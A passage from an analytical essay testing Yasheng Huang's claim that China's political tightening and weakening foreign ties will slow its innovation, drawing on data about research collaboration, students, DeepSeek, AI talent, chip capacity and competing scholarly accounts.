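- Foreign policy moved away from cooperation with the West and towards countries such as Russia.

Only the last three directly affect the institutions China borrowed. Term limits matter more for the succession, which Huang considers the most likely source of future instability. Kuo pointed out that the limit had applied to the presidency, not the Party leadership, where most of the power lies.

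Huang acknowledges that controls on social media and pressure on non-governmental organisations began under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. He also accepts that inequality fell under Xi and that the poorest fifth did better relative to overall growth. But he objects to Xi's methods, and says that tackling corruption or pollution did not require so much centralisation. He calls the overall approach "a Brezhnev-style solution" to the fear of a Soviet-style collapse.

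### How much openness China has lost

Research ties with the United States have weakened. Scientific American reported that 26.6 per cent of Chinese papers in one large database, or roughly 110,000, had a foreign co-author in 2018. By 2023, the share had fallen by about 7 percentage points, mainly because a smaller share of papers had American co-authors. But China's total output had almost doubled to 759,000 papers, so the number with foreign co-authors rose to nearly 150,000.

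A falling share can therefore mean that domestic Chinese research grew faster than foreign collaboration. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) favours this explanation. China's international share fell in all 20 fields studied between 2018 and 2022, by 2.7 points in engineering and by 17.3 in psychology. Security restrictions should have hit engineering much harder than psychology, so they are unlikely to be the main cause.

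Growth in domestic research cannot fully explain the decline in collaboration, though, because it would not reduce the amount of joint work. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* finds that US-China collaboration in critical technologies began to fall in 2019, even without adjusting for rising output. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a falling share of international collaboration in machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to less work between the two countries.

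The timing only partly fits Huang's end date of 2018. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that the tendency of American and Chinese researchers to work together was already low before 2015 and has fallen further since.

China's joint research with the European Union is increasing and may soon exceed its joint research with the United States, according to Research Information's *China "reshaping global research networks"*. *Network Evolution and National Interests* (2026) also finds that China's collaborative relationships have deepened. Chinese scientists now lead more of their joint studies with Americans, holding 45 per cent of leadership roles in 2023, up from 30 per cent in 2010, according to Bloomberg's *China Closing In on US as Leader in Global Science, Study Shows* (2025).

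Kuo suggested that China may have had foreign ties for long enough to carry on without them for a while. Huang replied that this could not work for semiconductors, which depend on collaboration. Chinese research on chips is already fairly self-contained. In 2024, 17 per cent of China's semiconductor papers were international collaborations, compared with 53 per cent of American ones, according to NCSES's *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026). China published 44 per cent of the world's semiconductor papers that year, so its researchers had many potential partners at home. But published papers are weak evidence of whether a country can make advanced chips without foreign equipment, which was closer to Huang's point.

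Student numbers have fallen further. The Institute of International Education's *Open Doors* report (2026) counts 254,458 Chinese students in the United States, 4 per cent fewer than a year earlier. According to Ifeng, a Chinese news site, the number peaked at about 373,000 in 2019/20 and has dropped every year since. It is now almost a third below the peak. Graduate students matter most for Huang's argument because they are the most likely to do research. Their number fell by 5 per cent in the latest year, to 114,043.

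Huang wrote in 2023 that China would "soon" feel the effects of losing Hong Kong's legal protections, but the city's stock market has since recovered. In 2025 Hong Kong led the world in money raised from new listings, helped by the Chinese battery maker CATL, which raised more than US$4 billion there. Investors may still trust Hong Kong's commercial law despite the political crackdown. Chinese companies may also have fewer alternatives now that New York is less welcoming.

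Foreign venture capital faces more obstacles. The American firm Sequoia Capital announced in 2023 that it would split off its Chinese business, and since January 2025 US rules have restricted American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and some AI.

Hong Kong's universities also remain useful to China. Futao Huang argues in *Hong Kong is China's global science gateway* (2026) that their separate rules and international staff reassure foreign partners. He warns that they could lose this role to Singapore if they become too much like mainland universities.

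### Beijing's part and Washington's

Huang's fourth premise is that Xi is removing China's scope, but Washington has removed some of it too. In 2018, the year China abolished term limits, the US Justice Department launched its China Initiative, which investigated many researchers with Chinese ties. A downturn in joint research that began in 2019 could reflect either government's policies. Beijing kept China's borders largely closed from 2020 until early 2023. The Quincy Institute describes a wider change in Chinese policy, from seeking integration into global science to using cooperation more strategically.

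Many of the newest restrictions are American:

| US measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list of research institutions | Names 130 foreign institutions, 88 of them Chinese, over alleged "problematic activities" | Updated in July 2026 |
| SIRA Act | Would ban the use of federal funds for work with blacklisted Chinese entities, including joint papers | Introduced in May 2026 |
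| White House budget office rule | Would extend NASA's limits on work with China to all federally funded scientists | Due to take effect in December 2026 |

China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's additions included Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's best-known universities. Science and Technology Daily's *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026) covers the bill, and Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026) covers the budget office's plan. All three outlets are Chinese state media and oppose the measures, but many American scientists also oppose them. The proposed rule drew nearly half a million public comments, and about 88 per cent of the 50,000 that the Washington Post analysed were negative.

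Washington has also made it harder for students to come. Ifeng reports that the Trump administration tried to impose a four-year limit on their stays, which a federal court blocked in September 2026. The administration has also proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student who first applies to work in the United States after graduating.

Which government cuts the ties hardly matters for Huang's prediction about innovation, because China loses the scope either way, but it matters a great deal for his explanation. If Chinese innovation slows because American universities turn Chinese researchers away, that would support his claim that China needs foreign institutions, but it would provide less evidence about the effects of autocracy.

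Huang opposes closing off basic research. He told Kuo in 2023 that open science "benefits everybody" and that the United States should do it with anyone, but accepted that there could be a debate about sensitive technology. He was defending a six-month extension of the 1979 science agreement, which had been days from expiring. Two Stanford physicists, Steve Kivelson and Peter Michelson, had gathered more than 1,000 endorsements for a letter in its favour, according to Scientific American's *Broken U.S.-China Science Cooperation Needs Repair, Not Persecution*.

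After several more extensions, the two governments renewed the agreement in December 2024 with a narrower focus. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* describes the narrowing as regrettable but still supports the agreement. When Xi visited the United States in September 2026, the two sides agreed to hold talks on AI, but the science agreement is not among the eight results listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The agreement provides a framework for cooperation but guarantees no funding, so the proposed budget office rule could leave it in force but covering very little American research.

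## Chinese AI and science as a test of the argument

Huang was optimistic about Chinese AI in 2018, the year he gives as the end of the reform era. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *China vs. the US* (2018), he said China was "surging ahead" in AI and big data because these fields suited the government's aims, such as its social credit system. Chinese developers also faced few privacy complaints or safeguards. He expected China to advance in anything that needed a lot of capital and served the state's goals, such as quantum computing and "maybe even microchips."

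Those reasons all concern scale, and none depends on the diversity of ideas that Huang's book treated as essential five years later. By then he was more pessimistic. He told The China Project that China had only government support left and conjectured that it could not keep up its earlier rate of success. He gave the example of semiconductors, where he doubted that China could advance alone.

In the same interview Huang said that "rebels create, conformists replicate". He was reading a biography of Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos. Many of the scientists there were communists or sympathisers in a capitalist country, while Huang guessed that the Soviet and Chinese scientists who followed them were communists in communist countries. This is weak evidence, because anyone who built a bomb after the first would be replicating it, whatever their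 politics. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, also later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident.

Huang seems to have said little, if anything, in public about DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model startled American competitors in January 2025. His interview with Schneider, Ottinger and Mäkelä (2024), *Imperial Legacy*, came out three months earlier. Any conclusion about AI since then is therefore inferred from his theory rather than forecast by him. The economist George Magnus reaches a similar conclusion in *China's innovation paradox* (2025), which describes DeepSeek as an island of excellence and argues that a lack of political freedom limits what China's AI companies can achieve.

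### What would count against Huang

If Huang is right, China should be good at scaling up known technologies and catching up with foreign leaders, but should invent fewer new methods. Its progress should also slow as the effects of lost foreign ties build up.

The theory does not include a timescale for that. A student who started a doctorate abroad in 2018 would have finished in about 2023 and might run a laboratory by 2030. The number of Chinese students in the United States peaked only in 2019/20, so most of the damage from the decline since then should still be to come. Good Chinese results in 2026 therefore cannot refute the predicted slowdown. But if ties stay weak and Chinese research has still not slowed by the early 2030s, the premise will be hard to defend.

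Huang's prediction about original work is easier to test now. It would look doubtful if foreign laboratories regularly adopted methods invented in Chinese ones, especially if the inventors had few ties abroad. Catching up does not count against Huang, because he expects it. A slowdown alone would not prove him right either, because American chip controls could also cause one.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

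The best Chinese models have nearly caught up with US models on standard tests. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out multi-step software tasks with little human help. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent.

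Such gaps can shrink just because a test has become too easy. Suppose the best American model improves from 80 to 95 points out of 100, and the best Chinese one from 68 to 92. The gap falls from 15 per cent to about 3 per cent, but the Chinese model still makes 1.6 times as many mistakes as the American one. Companies in both countries may also have stronger unreleased models.

Even so, China has clearly caught up a long way, which Huang's theory allows. He would find it harder to explain Chinese models moving well ahead in every area, because a leader has nobody to copy.

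### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, who ran a hedge fund, founded DeepSeek in 2023. *DeepSeek Inside* (Cusumano, 2025) reports that the company had about 200 employees when R1 appeared, while OpenAI had at least 3,500. Liang liked to hire young people and bookworms, according to *DeepSeek's CEO came out of nowhere to challenge Jensen Huang* (Burleigh, 2025). The political scientist Jennifer Lind (2025) writes in *How China achieved innovation without freedom* that most of DeepSeek's engineers trained in China.

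That last fact is awkward for Huang's argument, because most of the team did not benefit from academic freedom at places like MIT. They also came through a school system built around the gaokao, the university entrance exam, which Huang regards as a modern version of the Keju. If such schooling discourages people from asking questions, DeepSeek found many exceptions. But 200 people from a country of 1.4 billion may be very unusual, so the company is weak evidence of how the schools affect most students.

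Other features of DeepSeek fit Huang's argument better. It is a private company, and in CSET's translated interview *Mu-ming Poo*, the neuroscientist of that name says its small, young teams work largely without supervision. It also relied on Nvidia chips and on published foreign research, including the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which nearly all modern language models use. Its engineers learned foreign ideas by reading papers and code in China. Either government would find that harder to block than student visas, and Huang gives it little attention in his account of borrowed freedom.

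DeepSeek's work was part replication and part innovation. R1 came about four months after OpenAI's o1, which had shown that training a model to reason at length before answering could greatly improve its results. But DeepSeek had also found new ways to make models cheaper to train and run, and other laboratories adopted some of them. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025), also by Lind, credits Chinese models in general with significant innovation in architecture and training. This counts against a strict version of "conformists replicate", though it does not yet show that Chinese laboratories originate as much as American ones.

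DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. This is a kind of openness, but it may also be a response to export controls. A company without enough chips to serve users around the world can let them run the model themselves. But it then sees less of how people use its product, as Guo and Xu (2026) point out in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*.

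### Where AI researchers work

More elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, according to a Carnegie China study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. They looked at authors of papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, the field's most selective conference. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, gives the main results:

| Share of elite AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
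|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |

The study traced the full careers of a little over 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors, using histories that researchers had entered themselves. If Chinese and American authors differed in how fully they filled these in, the shares could be off by a few points. An error of that size could hardly explain a 19-point American lead turning into a 7-point Chinese one. Getting a paper into NeurIPS shows that a researcher is very good, but thousands of papers get in each year and few of them change the field.

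Ma and Yang attribute the shift to jobs in China's AI industry and to tighter American visa rules. The jobs reflect China's scale and the visa rules are American policy, so neither required the Chinese government to become more open. On most theories the trend is good for China, but on Huang's it is bad, because a researcher who stays in Beijing no longer benefits from the freedom of an American university.

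The United States has not lost the Chinese researchers it already had. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe American strength in AI as enduring and built on Chinese talent. In the Carnegie count, the share of US-based researchers whose first degree was from China rose by four percentage points. Probably most researchers who had already moved stayed, while more new graduates chose China.

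Some senior scientists are now moving from the United States to China. *Reverse Brain Drain* (Chen, 2026) examines American funding cuts and visa rules, along with Chinese recruitment packages, as reasons. These scientists bring American training and contacts, so China may gain scope for a while because US policy is driving them out. The supply of such scientists will shrink if fewer Chinese students go abroad.

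### Chips and computing power

China is furthest behind in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat these could remove, and used that to calculate how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

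Horinger's computing capacity is estimated at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, and even the upper figure is only about 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Horinger is expected to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Comparing the largest sites overstates the national gap. Guo and Xu put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. Their remote use of foreign data centres will equal about 1 million H100s in 2026, or 12 times Horinger's capacity, according to ServerNews, a Russian trade site that cites the South China Morning Post. It could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Smugglers also appear to have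 moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, based on trade data reported by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. So Chinese AI still depends heavily on foreign hardware.

Chips seem to be Huang's strongest case, although China's industry is still advancing. China has many engineers and the state has spent heavily on chips, but the country has lost access to much of the foreign supply chain and its chips still lag. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei. Epoch AI expects Chinese production to cut that to 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period.

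Huang's doubt about chips has therefore held up as a forecast that China would struggle to catch up, but less well as a claim that it could not advance. His explanation has also become harder to test. Somala and Bye blame export controls, which deny China equipment and components, but they would hold back a democracy too. In 2018, Huang himself called China "very dependent" on the United States, Japan and South Korea for key components.

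Huang puts today's China among the countries with too much scale and too little scope, but its most obvious shortage in AI is computing power, which is also a form of scale. He could reasonably answer that China lacks computing power because it lost the foreign ties that chipmaking needs. But that would mean scope and scale are not always in tension, though he often suggests they are.

### Measures of Chinese science

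Lind reports that China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025, ahead of Japan, Germany and France. China trains more doctoral graduates in science and engineering than any other country, and ranks among the leading innovators in patents and widely cited research.

Numbers of patents and doctorates mostly reflect scale, since a government can raise both by paying for them. Citations measure original work better, but researchers tend to cite their compatriots, which favours a country that publishes as much as China does. Guo and Xu use prizes instead, and say that major international AI awards have rarely, if ever, gone to breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions. But prizes can come decades after the work. The 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, recognised work on neural networks that went back to the 1980s, when China had hardly any researchers in the field.

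A better test would resemble Huang's historical index. Researchers could list the methods that today's AI models depend on, date each one, and record where its inventors worked and studied. If China's share of new methods kept rising while its ties abroad weakened, that would be strong evidence against Huang's argument.

### Lind: loosening control when necessary

Lind agrees with Huang that China gained from letting students, scientists and businesspeople take part in global networks. But she thinks the Party can keep political control and still open up wherever innovation requires it. She calls this "smart authoritarianism" and traces it partly to Singapore. Her main example is the technology industry. Beijing's crackdown began in 2020 and destroyed a huge amount of wealth, but the government has eased off considerably since 2023.

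Huang treats Xi's tightening as a break with the reform era, while Lind treats it as one phase of a cycle. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) support Lind's view in the case of AI. They find that since 2017 Beijing has shifted the balance between control and growth as its view of China's technology and economy has changed. If Beijing relaxes control when it thinks China is behind, China's recent success could lead it to tighten control again.

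Lind would also interpret falling student numbers differently. She compares China with the nineteenth-century United States, whose brightest students once went abroad but increasingly found good universities at home. On that view, fewer students leave because China needs foreign universities less. The comparison is useful, but American universities had far more independence from the state than Chinese ones do, which is what Huang thinks matters.

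Lind's theory has a similar weakness to Huang's. If both crackdowns and retreats count as smart authoritarianism, almost any policy fits. The theory would clearly fail only if Beijing saw that control was damaging innovation and tightened control anyway. Lind accepts that those who doubt China's future may prove right.

### Guo and Xu: weak demand and state control

Di Guo and Chenggang Xu of Stanford also expect China to fall short. Huang's point about competition between Chinese regions draws on Xu's earlier work with Yingyi Qian, but Guo and Xu emphasise demand much more than Huang does. They argue that the Party's control of resources holds down household income, so Chinese people cannot buy enough of what new technologies produce. They say high American wages give companies a reason to automate. They compare DeepSeek to Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in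 1957 although its wider economy never matched America's.

If Huang is right, restoring scientific exchange should help a great deal, but in Guo and Xu's account it would leave weak demand and deflation in place. They could also accept that Chinese laboratories will make some real breakthroughs, because they deny only that these will add up to an industrial revolution.

Some of their evidence is open to question. They say that no industrial revolution has emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism, but very few people could vote in Britain in the 1780s, and imperial Germany led the world in industrial chemistry. Chinese factories also install more industrial robots than factories in any other country, so demand for automation is not weak everywhere.

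ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recalls that Xu thought censorship would probably keep Chinese models from approaching the level of ChatGPT. The prediction failed, because although censors make Chinese chatbots avoid political subjects, the models have still become very good at mathematics and code. This matters for Huang too, because it suggests that political conformity can coexist with rapid progress in technical fields.

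### Huang Ping: application over breakthroughs

Huang Ping, a public policy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, accepts that China is weaker at original work but worries less about it. In a September 2025 essay, published in translation by Sinification as *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he describes China as poor at going "from 0 to 1" and good at going "from 1 to 10". He follows the philosopher Wu Guosheng, who says that Chinese culture values useful knowledge over knowledge for its own sake.

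He therefore advised China not to overinvest in basic research. He said government departments and state companies should instead become early customers for AI and let private firms choose what to develop. He also wanted China to stay open to foreign partners, but mainly because its strength in commercial products requires foreign markets.

If culture is the cause, neither foreign study nor political reform would do much for Chinese originality in the near future. Yasheng Huang's index is evidence against a cultural cause, since it shows Chinese inventiveness changing greatly over time. But the index mainly counts inventions, and Wu's claim is about science, so both could be right.

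By July 2026 Huang Ping had changed his emphasis. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, reports that Huang Ping now blames rigid, top-down performance measures in state universities for stifling creative work. This view is much closer to Yasheng Huang's, because it attributes the weakness to uniform institutions that China could change. But Huang Ping wants leading Chinese companies to take over basic AI research and the training of researchers from state universities, which would not require more foreign ties.

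None of these scholars has set out a formal test, but their arguments suggest what should count against each of them:

| Account | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Yasheng Huang | Chinese laboratories keep producing widely adopted new methods as their foreign ties shrink |
| Lind | Beijing keeps tightening control after it has seen AI companies suffer |
| Guo and Xu | AI raises productivity across the Chinese economy while the Party keeps control of resources |
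| Huang Ping, in 2025 | China leads in original methods, or falls behind in practical uses of AI |

Yasheng Huang, Guo and Xu, and Huang Ping all expect China to trail in original work, so evidence that it does would not show which of them is right. Comparing laboratories within China would be more useful, because they share a culture, a government and an economy but differ in how many foreign-trained researchers and foreign partners they have. If the laboratories with more of both produce more original work with similar funding and chips, that would favour Yasheng Huang's explanation over the other two.
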